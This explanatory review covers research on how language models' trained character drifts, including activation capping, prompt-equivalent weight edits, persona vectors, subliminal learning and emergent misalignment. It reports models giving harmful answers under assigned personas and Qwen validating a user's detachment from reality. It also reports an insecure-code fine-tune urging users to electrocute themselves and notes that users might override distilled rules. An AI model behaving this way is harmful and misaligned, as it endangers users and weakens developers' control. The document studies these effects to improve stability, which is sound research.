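After identifying the axis, the researchers had GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Kimi K2 play human users in conversations of up to 15 turns. The tested models, which had no system prompt, stayed near the assistant end of the axis when the user wanted help with coding or writing. They moved well away from it in therapy-like conversations and philosophical discussions about AI, whichever model played the user.

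The data mostly suggest that drift from a trained character is a direct reaction to the latest message rather than a buildup of small steps. The content of a user's message predicted fairly well where the next reply would fall relative to the model's usual character, with an R² of 0.53 to 0.77 (1 would be perfect prediction). It barely predicted how far that reply would move from the one before (R² of 0.10). Requests for checklists, technical explanations and edits kept models close to their usual character. Emotional disclosures, demands that a model describe its inner experience and requests for a particular authorial voice moved them away from it. A conversation can still move a model gradually, because each user message depends on what came before.

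If a model's character depends most on the latest message, practical questions should return it to the assistant character after it has drifted, and in one case they did. A user told Qwen to play a broker of illegal information, and its activations moved away from those typical of the assistant. The activations returned to the normal range after the user made a series of requests for ordinary explanations. Qwen had consistently answered harmful questions before those requests, but it refused the next harmful question about half the time.

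Distance from the assistant end predicts bad behavior only moderately well. Across many roles, the position of a first reply correlated at 0.39 to 0.52 with how often the model then answered a harmful question. The angel and demon roles were about equally far from the assistant end, but the model gave more harmful answers as a demon. A reader can't tell from a low projection alone whether the user requested a story or the model changed in a way nobody wanted. Some of the unrequested changes were serious. In one simulated conversation about AI consciousness, Qwen answered cautiously at first but ended by assuring a user whose family was worried about them that they were not losing touch with reality.

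Personas set by a prompt tend to drift in the opposite direction, toward the default assistant. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) cites work by Li and colleagues in which instructions lost much of their effect within eight rounds, perhaps because the model pays less attention to the system prompt as the conversation grows. Reani and colleagues also saw models move back toward their defaults over 100 turns. Drift in both directions could occur because the most recent text has the most influence, so that a model acts more like an ordinary assistant after many ordinary requests and more like a confidant after many confessions.

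Attention may not fully explain whether a prompted persona holds. *The Persona Is Still There, but Who Is Speaking?* (2026) examines a failure in which the persona is still visible in the conversation but no longer at the system level. This case can help show whether a persona holds because it is still in the context or because it has the authority of a system prompt.

### Holding the activations in range

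*The Assistant Axis* also tests a way to prevent drift, called activation capping. While the model generates a reply, the program adjusts the activations at several layers:

new h = h − v · min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0)

Here v has length 1 and τ is the lowest projection allowed. If τ is 5, a reply with a projection of 7 gives min(2, 0) = 0, so nothing changes. A reply with a projection of 3 gives min(−2, 0) = −2, so the program adds 2v, which raises the projection to 5. The researchers set τ at about the assistant's typical projection.

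Capping reduced harmful replies to prompts that assigned a harmful persona by nearly 60 percent in Qwen and Llama, without measurably lowering scores on four benchmarks of instruction following, general knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence. These results are impressive but probably somewhat inflated, because the researchers tried many combinations of layers and caps and chose the one that did best on these same tests. None of the benchmarks measured fiction or role-play. The cap acts on any reply that is less assistant-like than τ, including one in the voice of a villain the user asked for. Qwen would still take on a role when capped, but nobody measured how well it played one.

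Other language models played the human users in all these conversations. The tested models had 27 to 70 billion parameters and no training in extended reasoning, and none was a frontier model even when the study appeared.

### Drift in real coding sessions

Coding looked safe in the simulated conversations. Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *ContextEcho*, found a change after real coding sessions, which can run to thousands of steps. Software developers and other volunteers donated 57 sessions with the coding agents Claude Code and Codex CLI. The researchers copied a session at some point, asked the copy an unrelated question and then threw the copy away, so the question couldn't disturb the session itself. A typical question was which programming language the model liked best. Claude Sonnet 4.6 rated the answer from 0 to 3 for how closely it matched the usual manner of an assistant. The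 same model also answered after meaningless filler text of the same length, which gives

drift gap = average score after filler − average score after the real session

In the main test, 23 models continued from one Claude Code session. The gap was at least 0.30 for 17 of them. Claude Haiku 4.5 had a gap of 0.83, while Opus 4.1 showed no clear change. A later extension to newer models found the largest gap in Claude Opus 5, at 1.20, and almost none in GPT-6. Neither the developer nor extra reasoning training predicted which models would change.

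Across all 57 sessions, the change was already present a tenth of the way in and declined slightly after that. Coding agents periodically replace a long history with a summary, but this made almost no difference on average. Excerpts from unrelated sessions and shuffled excerpts from the same session produced similar changes, so apparently the context only needed to contain real work.

It is debatable how much of this is a change of character. When asked what they were, models gave much the same answers after filler as after coding. The main change was in their willingness to name a favorite. On the rating scale, "I don't have preferences" counts as ideal behavior and "Python" as drift, but some developers would prefer the direct answer. The models in the main test were also continuing a transcript written by Claude, so some may have been imitating its manner.

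The average size of the effect also depends on the judge. The main judge found a gap of 0.165 for Claude Sonnet 5 across the 57 sessions, but the five judges in a separate check disagreed even on whether the average was positive or negative. They agreed, though, on which models changed more. Counts of hedging phrases and statements of preference, which need no judge, also showed a shift in the representative session. Ding and colleagues have good evidence that the manner of some models changes during coding, but much weaker evidence for any particular estimate of how much.

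A reminder of about 78 tokens brought nearly all models' scores close to the maximum. The reminder stated outright that the models had no aesthetic preferences, so they were repeating what they had just read. In tests of whether models kept to a requested output format, the reminder worked no better than a similar exchange that never mentioned the model's identity.

### Opinions after argument and reading

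Long conversations can change a model's views as well as its manner. *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models* asked models about moral dilemmas and safety questions before and after they argued with another model. In a separate test, models answered political questions before and after reading long texts or researching political figures online. The researchers recorded each model's stated view and its choice of action in a task where the options implied a position. The table gives the percentage of cases in which each changed.

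| | GPT-5, stated view | GPT-5, action | Claude Sonnet 4, stated view | Claude Sonnet 4, action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | 54.7 | 40.6 | 24.9 | 40.0 |
| One-sided persuasion | 72.7 | 43.3 | 27.2 | 37.8 |
| Reading | 13.5 | 10.1 | 18.4 | 17.8 |
| Own research | 1.7 | 9.9 | 10.6 | 14.9 |

GPT-5 was easier than Claude to argue out of a stated view, but Claude changed more after reading. Stated views shifted within the first few rounds of persuasion, while actions kept changing as the conversation went on. Claude's actions changed in about 40 percent of debates, and a test that ended early or measured only stated opinions would have missed part of this effect.

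These percentages would be lower for a typical question. Two models had taken opposite sides on each of the safety questions, so at least one of them may already have been close to giving the other answer. The repeated emoji questions suggest that some answers would also have changed if the question had simply been asked again, without any debate. It is also reasonable for a model to change its mind after hearing a good argument. The changes after reading are harder to defend as reasonable if they depend on which author a user happened to upload. Grok 4 changed its stated view on 27.2 percent of the political questions after reading.

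### Where models go when no human is present

In *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, Ko and Geiping (2026) looked for attractors, which are states that a system settles into from many starting points. They had models debate 20 controversial topics for 20 turns, either with a copy of themselves or with a different model, and with no human to steer the conversation back to practical matters. They converted each reply into an embedding and subtracted the average for its topic, so that the result reflected style and approach more than subject.

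Conversations between copies began in much the same region and then separated, with each model heading for its own. The same thing happened when the copies had no side to defend, and repeated runs ended in similar places. To measure the separation, Ko and Geiping used a score for each model A:

S(A) = average squared distance from A's final replies to those of the nearest other model ÷ spread of A's final replies

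Every model scored above 1, which the paper interprets as a sign of separate regions. But the average squared distance between two sets of points equals the spread of the first, plus the spread of the second, plus the squared distance between their centers, so the score is above 1 even if the two sets overlap completely. With equal spreads, complete overlap would give a score of 2, and half of the eight models scored less than that. The repeated runs and the gradual separation are better evidence, along with the finding by Sun and colleagues that a classifier could identify which model had written a single reply.

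When different models debated, each became more like the other, but to different degrees. Claude Haiku kept its own style, while its partners shifted toward that style and began to comment on the conversation itself. GPT-4.1 nano was especially easy to influence. A model's character in a long exchange therefore depends partly on the other participants.

The best-known attractor appeared in Claude Opus 4. Ko and Geiping cite Anthropic's finding that in more than 90 percent of conversations between two copies, the models moved from philosophy to expressions of gratitude and then to near-wordless symbols. Anthropic called this a "spiritual bliss" state. The pattern was very stable across conversations, but someone who knew the model only as a coding assistant would not have predicted it. One unconfirmed explanation is that small tendencies grow because each copy returns a slightly stronger version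 of what it receives.

### Telling a model to stop pretending

The experiments described so far mostly put pressure on a model's character through ordinary conversation, but researchers can also prompt a model to drop its character. In *Open Character Training*, Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025) used such prompts to compare traits set by training with traits set by a system prompt or by activation steering. They gave each of three models (Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 3 4B) 11 characters in turn, including sarcastic, poetic, loving and malicious ones.

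The researchers train the model in three stages. First, they write a constitution of about ten first-person statements, for example that the assistant uses gentle teasing to keep a conversation friendly. In the second stage, which they call distillation, they train the model with DPO. The preferred answers come from a larger model that has the constitution in its instructions, and the rejected answers come from the model in training, which gets the same prompts without the constitution. In the final stage, introspection, the partly trained model writes 10,000 reflections on its own character and holds 2,000 conversations with itself. The researchers then fine-tune it on these texts, which contain details of the character that are not in the constitution.

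To measure how training changed models' preferences, researchers repeatedly offered each model two traits from a list of about 150 and told it to adopt one without saying which. A judge then inferred the choice from the model's reply. The three models' preferences had an average correlation of 0.44 before training and 0.87 after training on the loving constitution, so they had become more alike. The trained models also avoided traits opposed to those in the constitution, even when the constitution didn't mention them.

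For their main comparison, Maiya and colleagues trained a classifier to recognize the 11 characters from the models' replies, then tested whether the traits persisted when they told the models to ignore any role-play and answer in line with their true identity. Traits set by a system prompt often gave way to a generic helpful assistant. Traits set by steering persisted well in Llama and Gemma but poorly in Qwen. Distillation did better on average, and the full training did best.

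Another test put a reply from the original, untrained model into the conversation and asked the trained model to tell the user more. The classifier's F1 score is near 1 if it finds most replies by each character and seldom names the wrong character. A judge model compared pairs of replies for coherence, and the table shows how often it preferred the fully trained model's reply.

| | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B | Gemma 3 4B |
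|---|---|---|---|
| F1 after an out-of-character reply, distillation alone | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.84 |
| F1 after an out-of-character reply, full training | 0.95 | 0.86 | 0.95 |
| More coherent than with a system prompt | 89.2% | 93.4% | 56.5% |
| More coherent than with steering | 78.4% | 94.4% | 82.1% |
| More coherent than with distillation alone | 77.0% | 75.4% | 87.9% |

The F1 scores show that introspection helped a model keep its character despite one contrary example in the context. The coherence results are less reliable because the judge was GLM 4.5 Air, which had also supplied the preferred answers during distillation. It may have rated replies higher because they resembled its own. This matters less for the comparison with distillation alone, since both models in that comparison were trained on GLM's answers.

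Instructions to stop role-playing also apply differently to the two kinds of model. When the sarcasm comes from a system prompt, the model has good reason to treat it as the role to drop, but when training has made sarcasm the default, a sarcastic reply may be the most natural way to obey. The experiment therefore shows that training changes which character a model treats as its own. It doesn't show that the model would stay sarcastic if a user asked for a serious answer, which most developers would not want.

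Maiya and colleagues report that training did little harm to general ability except with the malicious character, whose constitution encourages misleading answers. That is broadly right, but Qwen's score on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, fell by about 7 points with both benign characters they tested.

### Learning the manner of a trait without the substance

A classifier can recognize sarcasm from the wording of a reply, but other traits are harder to verify because an assistant might write "let me double-check that" without checking anything. In *Disposition Distillation at Small Scale*, Sadasivan (2026) tried to train five models with 0.6 to 2.3 billion parameters to check their work, admit uncertainty and use corrections.

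Before releasing his results, Sadasivan reran the tests and withdrew two apparent gains from training a Qwen model with 0.6 billion parameters. The model had gained 15.3 points on a programming test and 33.9 on a measure of how well it handled uncertainty. The original programming test had cut off long answers, which hurt the untrained model more. With enough room to finish, the trained model scored 8 points lower. The gain in handling uncertainty disappeared once the same judging instructions applied to both models.

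After training, the model sounded as if it were correcting itself, but when someone pointed out an error it recovered only 7.5 percent of the time, down from 10.5 percent before training. A Gemma model trained on French cooking lost facts that were in its training examples, and the share of required points its answers covered fell from 45.2 to 37.9 percent. Sadasivan suggests that the training reinforced style at the expense of content because the examples all shared one style while their content varied. Weakening selected parts of the network also failed, as did trying to read the model's confidence from its activations.

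Maiya and colleagues used larger models, far more training text and traits that consist largely of manner, so model size alone can't explain the difference between the two studies. But Sadasivan's models would probably also have scored highly on their classifier for phrases such as "let me reconsider". Stable wording is evidence of a stable manner, but testing a trait like honesty about uncertainty requires checking what the model gets right.

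### Firmer values and their cost

Choices test values more directly than wording does. In *Does Moral Reasoning Training Help or Hurt?*, Singh (2026) trained models on a game where two players repeatedly decide whether to cooperate, and rewarded either moral actions or moral reasoning on top of the game's own payoff. Singh then gave the models 30 short dilemmas, with each option rated from 0 to 1 for how unethical it was, and added system instructions that assigned a contrary persona.

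These personas raised the average rating of Gemma 2 27B's choices by 0.162 without training that rewarded moral reasoning, and by only 0.031 with it. The difference also appeared in a larger test with 205 dilemmas. Training that rewarded only the game's payoff had little effect, and a random reward combined with the same exposure to contrary personas did not protect the model, so something about the moral reward seems to have reduced the personas' influence. One kind of persona still made the trained model's choices clearly worse. The evidence from two smaller models was weaker, and for Llama 3.1 8B it was inconclusive.

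The 27-billion-parameter model became harder to talk out of its values, but its accuracy on 200 ordinary moral questions with no contrary persona fell from 78.0 to 66.5 percent. By that test's standards, it had become somewhat worse at applying those values.

Companies have better access to large models, but they have published little that isolates the effect of an unusual system prompt on character. Anthropic's automated audit of at least one model includes a section on character traits. According to *Constitutional Adherence*, an outside summary, the company also has one model construct situations in which Claude must choose between following its constitution and acting as a generic assistant would, and scores the results from −3 to +3 on 15 dimensions. An overall score can't show how much Claude's behavior changes between a routine system prompt and a strange one. Askell and colleagues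 acknowledge in the constitution that Claude may not always live up to it.

Anthropic's account of its own training suggests that varying the training contexts helps make a model's character more stable. When it trained Claude 4, nearly all of the training examples for avoiding harm were chats in which the model had no tools. Anthropic later added more varied system prompts and definitions of tools that the task didn't require, while leaving the users' requests unchanged. This substantially reduced harmful behavior by models acting as agents. Anthropic also found that training on situations like those in a test can suppress bad behavior in that test without reliably improving the model's behavior in other situations. A character that looks stable in a developer's tests may therefore be stable only in similar contexts.

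## When a prompt and a weight change do the same work

A developer who wants a sarcastic assistant can ask for sarcasm in the system prompt or train the model to be sarcastic. On an ordinary question, a user might not be able to tell which the developer did. For a single step of a model's computation, an exact formula gives the weight change that has the same effect as a given prompt. The formula also helps explain why it is hard to replace a prompt with a permanent weight change.

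### The weight change equivalent to a prompt

A language model consists of a stack of blocks. In each block, an attention layer combines information from the current token and earlier ones, and a small network called an MLP (multilayer perceptron) then processes the result. The MLP first multiplies its input, a list of numbers, by a matrix of trained weights, W. In the simplest version of the block, the prompt affects the MLP only through this input.

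Suppose the attention layer's output for some token is a without the prompt and a + d with it, so d is what the prompt contributes. We want a change ΔW that gives the same result when the prompt is missing:

(W + ΔW)a = W(a + d)

Subtracting Wa from both sides leaves ΔW·a = Wd. Many matrices satisfy this. Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Learning without training*, proved that the smallest one, measured by the sum of its squared entries, is

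ΔW = (Wd)aᵀ / ‖a‖²

Here aᵀ is a written as a row, and ‖a‖² is the sum of its squared entries, which must not be zero. Multiplying ΔW by a gives Wd, as required, because aᵀa equals ‖a‖² and cancels the denominator. Every column of ΔW is a multiple of Wd, so ΔW has rank one, the lowest rank a nonzero matrix can have.

For example, suppose each token is represented by two numbers, W has the rows (2, 1) and (0, 3), a = (1, 0), and d = (0, 1). Without the prompt, the result is Wa = (2, 0). With the prompt, it is W(a + d) = (3, 3). Since Wd = (1, 3), the formula gives a ΔW with the rows (1, 0) and (3, 0), so the patched matrix W + ΔW has the rows (3, 1) and (3, 3). Multiplying the patched matrix by a gives (3, 3), the same result as with the prompt.

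Now take a different token, for which a = (0, 1). The original and patched matrices both give (1, 3), because a patch has no effect on inputs at right angles to the a it was made for. The prompt would still affect this token. If it again contributed d = (0, 1), the result would be (2, 6), and reproducing that would take a different patch, with rows (0, 1) and (0, 3). In a real model, d also varies, because attention picks out different parts of the prompt for different tokens. One prompt therefore corresponds to many weight changes, one for each token the model processes.

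Activation steering would handle this example better. Adding the fixed vector d to the attention output gives the right answer for both tokens, because the example assumes that the prompt contributes the same d each time. Dherin and colleagues point out that in blocks where some information bypasses the MLP, their formula has a second part that adds a vector, which closely resembles steering.

The result follows from algebra alone, so it holds for any prompt and any weights, including the random ones a network has before training. It therefore can't explain why trained models learn well from prompts. Dherin and colleagues also show that adding the prompt one token at a time produces a series of patches in the form of gradient descent, the procedure used in ordinary training, but they acknowledge that any series of added changes can take that form. They establish a closer match only for a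 simplified kind of attention with specially chosen weights, where reading the examples in a prompt is equivalent to one step of training on them.

### Extending the formula to real models

Innocenti and Achour extended the formula to every token position, to later blocks and to blocks that normalize their inputs (*A Simple Generalisation of the Implicit Dynamics of In-Context Learning*, 2025). They tested it on small networks that solve regression problems. Goldwaser, Munn and colleagues then worked out the weight changes for models such as Google's Gemma (*Equivalence of Context and Parameter Updates in Modern Transformer Blocks*, 2026).

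A Gemma MLP multiplies its input by two matrices, so each needs a rank-one patch of the same form as before. These patches correct the computation inside the MLP, but the prompt's contribution also bypasses the MLP and reaches the block's output directly. In older models, changing a constant added at the end of the MLP could account for this part. Gemma has no such constant, so Goldwaser and colleagues change the factors that scale each entry of the MLP's output. If an entry needs to rise by 6 and its unscaled value is 2, its factor rises by 3. This works unless the unscaled value is exactly zero. Once the first block produces the right output, the second receives the same input as it would with the prompt, and the same method works there and in every later block.

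They tested this on Gemma 3 models with 1 and 4 billion parameters. One prompt asked for a one-sentence weather forecast for Mars from the perspective of a slightly annoyed robot. They report that the model with patched weights and no prompt produced the same text as the prompted model, with almost identical scores for the possible next tokens. But the procedure computed new patches for every token and had to run the model with the full prompt to calculate them, so no single set of weights produced the whole forecast.

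Skianis and Likas (2026), in *Weight-Space Programming Writes In-Context Learning and Matches Fine-Tuning in Language Models*, tried to make such a patch permanent. They used six simple tasks: giving antonyms, capitals, past tenses and French translations, doubling a number, and adding 7 to a number. They computed the patch for 16 example questions and added the average to the weights of Qwen2.5-0.5B. The model then answered 13 percent of new questions correctly, compared with 89 percent when the examples were in the prompt. Most of the successes were on capitals. They caution that a better implementation might score higher, but the two-number example would lead us to expect a low score.

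### Training a model to behave as if it had the prompt

Context distillation looks for a single set of weights that works for many questions. Write z for the prompt, w for the original weights and w′ for the new ones. As Cai, Li and colleagues (2024) put it in *On the Transformations across Reward Model, Parameter Update, and In-Context Prompt*, the aim is to minimize the divergence between the original model with the prompt and the new model without it. With the KL divergence, this is

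average over questions x of KL( p(y | z, x; w) ‖ p(y | x; w′) )

To distill an instruction to be rude, a developer would collect questions, record how the model answers them when told to be rude, and train it to give the same answers without being told. Maiya and colleagues used a similar distillation stage, but their prompted answers came from a larger model. If the divergence between the prompted and distilled models were zero for every possible x, nobody could tell them apart by their replies, but training covers only the collected questions.

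After distillation, the model no longer has to process a long prompt in every conversation, which frees space in the context for other text. But Cai and colleagues note that a prompt is easier to understand, adjust and extend than a change to the weights.

In experiments by Skianis and Likas, distillation nearly matched the prompt when the questions used the labels "Input" and "Output". The small Qwen model scored 0.3 percent with no examples, 89.3 percent with 16 examples in the prompt and 88.0 percent after distillation from those examples. When the researchers changed the labels to "Q" and "A", the distilled model fell to 61.9 percent while the prompted one stayed at 89.1. On five further wordings, the distilled model averaged 20.5 percent, while the prompted model averaged 79.9 percent with examples in the new wording.

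The last comparison is somewhat unfair to distillation, since the prompt included examples in each wording and the training data didn't. A developer could distill from many wordings at once. But rewriting a prompt takes seconds, and the new version can change the model's behavior immediately.

### Models that edit another model's weights

Researchers have found that a frontier model can change another model's behavior without training, by reading its weights and rewriting some of them. This is called weight-space programming. Skianis and Likas gave four frontier models (Claude Fable 5.1, Claude Opus 5.5, Gemini 4 Argon and GPT-6 Astra) 16 examples and access to a small model's weights. The frontier models could run the small model up to 50 times, but nobody told them how in-context learning works.

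In the main experiment, the edits from completed runs averaged between 88.5 and 93.0 percent, about the same as the prompt. These averages overstate the method's reliability, since Opus 5.5 failed to finish 4 of its 18 runs and averaged 80.5 percent with those included. Three of the editors also wrote extra examples. When the researchers told Fable, Gemini and Astra to use only the 16 examples provided, all three did worse on average than ordinary fine-tuning on the same examples, though Gemini only slightly.

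Most often, an editor measured how the examples shift the model's activations at the last token of the question, then wrote this shift into the MLP along with a detector that turns it on. Fable's median edit changed 8,512 of the model's 494 million weights. Earlier work had found that the shift is nearly the same for every question in a task, which is probably why one fixed edit can succeed here. But the detectors responded mainly to the question format. They were typically about two-thirds as active on the other five tasks as on their own, and inactive on ordinary text. An edit made for antonyms could therefore interfere with a question about capitals in the same format.

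Another experiment tried to replace the prompt "Let's think step by step", which makes Qwen2.5-1.5B more likely to reason before answering when added to a school mathematics question. Skianis and Likas gave the editors 16 worked solutions, without mentioning reasoning or the phrase, and asked for a change that would improve answers to the question without the prompt. The scores are averages over four runs, each tested on 200 new problems.

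| Model and prompt | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Original, question only | 40.8% |
| Original, with "Let's think step by step" | 59.0% |
| Original, with 16 worked solutions | 67.4% |
| Edited, question only | 59.1% |
| Edited, with "Let's think step by step" | 58.4% |

The near-exact tie between the phrase and the edit is partly luck, since a score on 200 problems has a standard error of about 3.5 points and the edited models ranged from 57 to 64 percent. But the 18-point gain is much too large to be chance. Adding the phrase to an edited model didn't help any further, which is what should happen if the phrase and the edit have the same effect. The edited models wrote out their reasoning in almost every answer.

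The edits didn't all work the same way internally. In one run, the edit shifted the activations in almost the same direction as the phrase did, with a cosine similarity of 0.95 (1 means the same direction and 0 means at right angles). In the other three runs the similarity was 0.52, 0.50 and 0.16, yet the run with the lowest similarity still scored 57 percent. So a weight change can have the same visible effect as a prompt without producing the same internal state.

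### Persona vectors

In 2025, Chen and colleagues applied similar measurements to character by introducing persona vectors. A persona vector is the direction in which a model's activations move when the model displays a trait such as sycophancy. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), researchers can extract one automatically from a plain description of the trait.

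In *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, Bas and Novak (2025) used this method on 50 behaviors in Llama 3.1 8B. For each behavior, they wrote five prompts that call for it and five that call for the opposite or neutral behavior. They combined each prompt with 20 questions, for 200 examples, and recorded the activations at the 15th layer. The persona vector is the difference between the average activations under the two kinds of prompt. Developers can use it for activation steering or to monitor how far a conversation has moved toward the trait, much as they can use the Assistant Axis to monitor movement away from the assistant.

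Researchers compute a persona vector from the difference in activations between prompts, so prompts move the activations along it by construction. Whether fine-tuning does too is less obvious. The textbook suggests using persona vectors to correct unwanted changes in character caused by fine-tuning. This would make most sense if fine-tuning that changes a trait moved the activations in roughly the same direction as a prompt for that trait.

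Skianis and Likas provide some evidence of overlap, though for tasks rather than traits. In the small Qwen model, the shift caused by fine-tuning had an average cosine similarity of 0.41 to 0.54 with the shift caused by examples in the prompt, depending on the training method. Random weight changes of the same size scored between 0 and 0.14. The similarity rose to between 0.72 and 0.82 after the last layer, but that layer determines the answer, so two models that answer alike should be similar there. A weight change can also work without this overlap. With Gemini's edits for the two arithmetic tasks, Llama-3.2-1B answered every question correctly, although the similarity was about zero. The results could differ for character, which studies of emergent misalignment test more directly.

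### Steering compared with prompting

Bas and Novak set out to compare prompting, steering and fine-tuning on their 50 behaviors, but report scores only for prompting and steering. GPT-4.1 rated from 0 to 100 how strongly each response showed the behavior.

| Kind of behavior | Prompting | Steering |
|---|---|---|
| Personality traits, such as extraversion | 87.9 | 90.8 |
| Harmful tendencies, such as deception | 69.4 | 71.3 |
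| Types of character, such as a pirate | 88.7 | 67.1 |
| Public figures, such as Marie Curie | 89.1 | 51.4 |

Steering did about as well as prompting on the first two and much worse on the others. Bas and Novak conclude that steering can strengthen dispositions the model already has but can't supply knowledge. Playing Marie Curie requires knowing facts about her life as well as adopting a certain manner, and putting her name in a prompt helps the model retrieve those facts. Their explanation is plausible, but they steered at only one layer, and a different layer might have worked better for public figures.

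Steering also damaged the replies more than prompting did. Average coherence was 49.3, compared with about 88 for prompting, and relevance to the question was 44.0, compared with 78.6 and 82.4 for the two prompted models. Stronger steering made both worse, while the trait became more visible up to a moderate strength and then faded. If the averages include the strongest settings, they exaggerate the damage steering does at a sensible strength. Even so, a high score for extraversion doesn't mean that the steered model's replies were coherent or relevant.

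The study has no fine-tuning scores, so it can't show whether training a trait into the weights works more like a prompt or more like steering. Distillation might work more like a prompt, because it trains on replies in which the model could draw on all its information about Marie Curie.

### Reciting a rule and applying it

How a developer puts an instruction into the weights matters as much as the instruction. Saka (2026) tested this in *Can Language Models Learn While They Think?*, using hidden rules about sets of three numbers. A rule might be that the numbers must increase.

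Saka first trained Qwen3-8B for 20 passes on the sentence stating the rule. The model could then recite the rule perfectly but applied it no better than guessing. Its AUROC, the chance that it rates a random case that fits the rule above a random case that doesn't, was 0.50, compared with 0.85 when the rule was in the prompt. Adding the evidence for the rule to the training text made no difference.

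He then used context distillation on the same part of the network. The model judged new cases with the rule in its prompt, and training taught it to make the same judgments without the rule. This time it scored 0.86, close to the prompt's 0.88. The first test covered 30 games and the second 20, so they aren't perfectly comparable, but the gap between their scores is too large for that to explain. In a larger test with 100 games and a different form of fine-tuning, distillation scored 0.83 and the prompt 0.84.

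These results make sense given what each kind of training changes. Training on a sentence s raises the probability that the model will write s. Putting s in a prompt changes the probability of the reply y because post-training has taught the model to follow instructions in its prompt. Training on s does not require the model to treat s as an instruction when s is absent from the prompt. Distillation directly trains p(y | x), the probability of the reply given the input x, so the model learns what to do even if it never learns to state the rule.

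Training on text can still teach behavior. Maiya and colleagues changed their models' character partly by training on thousands of varied reflections and conversations, whereas Saka repeated a single sentence many times. But Saka found a similar problem in his experiments with facts. After training on 100 facts, a larger Qwen model recalled 78 percent of them when a rephrased question used the layout of the training text, but only 30 percent when it came in the usual chat format. With the fact in the prompt, the model recalled 80 percent in the chat format.

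The training could also damage unrelated abilities. Teaching Qwen3-4B 30 facts one after another lowered its score on school mathematics from 86.5 to 48.5 percent. About two-thirds of the drop came from answers that lacked the required marker, and the rest from worse reasoning. Distilling a rule into the 8-billion-parameter model lowered the score by only 1 to 1.5 points, even though it changed the weights by a larger relative amount.

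Saka also compared reading a long document with training on it, one small step at a time. On a set of books, Qwen3-1.7B predicted the text no better with 32,000 tokens of context than with 2,000. Adjusting its weights as it read the same books reduced its prediction error by about 5 percent. Context helped more on a test of finding information in a document. Qwen3-4B got 84 percent right with the whole document in context and 32 percent with only the end of it. When the model trained on the whole document and then answered with only the end in context, it got 31 percent. Training had apparently taught it the vocabulary and style but not the details, which remained available only in the context. Researchers have reported better retrieval with methods that train the model in advance to use such updates.

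### Traits passed on through unrelated data

Fine-tuning can also give a model a trait that nobody could find by reading the training data. Cloud and colleagues called this subliminal learning in 2025. In the basic experiment, they use a system prompt to tell a "teacher" model that it loves cats, then have it continue lists of random-looking numbers. They remove anything that isn't a number and fine-tune a "student" model on the rest. The student sometimes names the cat as its favorite animal, although its training data never mentioned animals.

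In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with several animals. LoRA is a common form of fine-tuning that leaves each original matrix unchanged and trains a small addition to it. The rank of this addition limits how complex it can be. At rank one, it has the same form as the patch in the formula above, except that it stays the same for every token. The trait passed to the student most strongly at intermediate ranks, such as 8 for cats and 64 for eagles, and disappeared when they trained all of the weights. One possible reason is that at these ranks, the easiest way to imitate the teacher's numbers also gives the student some of the teacher's preference.

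The trait also depended heavily on the system prompt. In the rank-32 run with a preference for wolves, the student mentioned wolves in 50.4 percent of its answers when tested with the default Qwen system prompt used in training, but in 12.9 percent with no system prompt. The rate before training was 8.9 percent. In a rank-8 run whose training prompt identified the model as ChatGPT, the rate was 97.9 percent with that prompt and 0.9 percent with the Qwen prompt. Switching off the trained addition only at the word "Qwen" in the default prompt removed most of the effect.

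"Artifact" may be too strong a word for all of these findings. Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably in GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models through OpenAI's fine-tuning service, whose training method OpenAI doesn't disclose. Nief and colleagues could therefore examine only open models, and they found no effect in Llama 3.1.

The teacher's preference came from a few readable sentences in its prompt, and removing them would remove their effect. The student got the same preference through fine-tuning, so a developer who noticed it would have no such sentences to remove. Fine-tuning results can't show whether a model would also pick up the preference from number lists in its prompt.

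### How long the effect lasts, where it applies and who can cancel it

Unlike a prompt, a change to the weights lasts beyond the conversation, but later training can undo it. When Skianis and Likas trained the small model on French translation and then on adding 7, its translation accuracy fell from 69–78 percent to 1–12 percent, depending on the training method. Other pairs of tasks interfered less.

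A weight change can remain intact but stop affecting the model's behavior. In one run, Gemini wrote an antonym edit that scored 90.5 percent. Then, without being told about the first edit, it edited the same model to answer questions about capitals. The antonym edit's weights hadn't changed, but its score fell to zero because the second edit made the model treat every question as one about capitals.

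Weight changes also tend to apply in either too few contexts or too many. The distilled model often failed with unfamiliar wording. A fixed shift with no detector applied too broadly and nearly tripled the model's perplexity (a measure of how badly it predicts each next token) on ordinary text. Prompts are also easier to combine than weight changes. With examples of two tasks in one prompt, the small model averaged 91 percent across them. When the researchers trained it separately on each task and added the weight changes together, two of the three training methods averaged below 50 percent.

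A user can cancel an instruction in a prompt more directly than a trained tendency. If the system prompt asks for rudeness and the user asks for politeness, the model can compare the two instructions and may have learned whose takes priority. But if the rudeness was distilled into the weights, only the user's instruction is left in the context. That could make the rudeness easier to override, since the model can no longer tell that the developer asked for it. Users might also get around a rule against discussing competitors more easily after a company distills it than when it was in the system prompt.

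Training can also make a model worse at following new instructions, as in Dierking and colleagues' experiments. Saka tested whether a model trained on one rule could still follow a different rule in its prompt. Gentle distillation barely affected this ability, lowering AUROC from 0.82 to 0.81. Training at four times the rate, with correct answers instead of the model's own judgments, lowered AUROC from 0.77 to 0.59.

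The developer could preserve the user's control by including requests to stop among the questions x in the distillation formula. If the prompted model becomes polite when a user objects to its rudeness, the developer can train the unprompted model on those replies too. The unprompted model would then learn both to be rude and to stop when a user objects, at least for objections similar to those in the training data.

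## How narrow fine-tuning changes character broadly

Fine-tuning on a single task can change a model's behavior on unrelated tasks. In the best-known case, a model trained only to write insecure code also recommended crimes and praised dictators. Betley and colleagues reported this in 2025 and called it emergent misalignment. Their result is strong evidence that a small change to the weights can alter an assistant's behavior in many contexts. How large the change is, and whether it amounts to a new character, depends a lot on how researchers measure it.

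### The insecure-code experiment

Betley and colleagues (*Emergent Misalignment*, 2025; *Nature*, 2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 ordinary requests for Python code, each answered with code that contained a security flaw. They asked the fine-tuned model questions unrelated to programming, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. In some answers, it told users to electrocute themselves, suggested violence as a way to make money quickly, or called for eradicating humanity.

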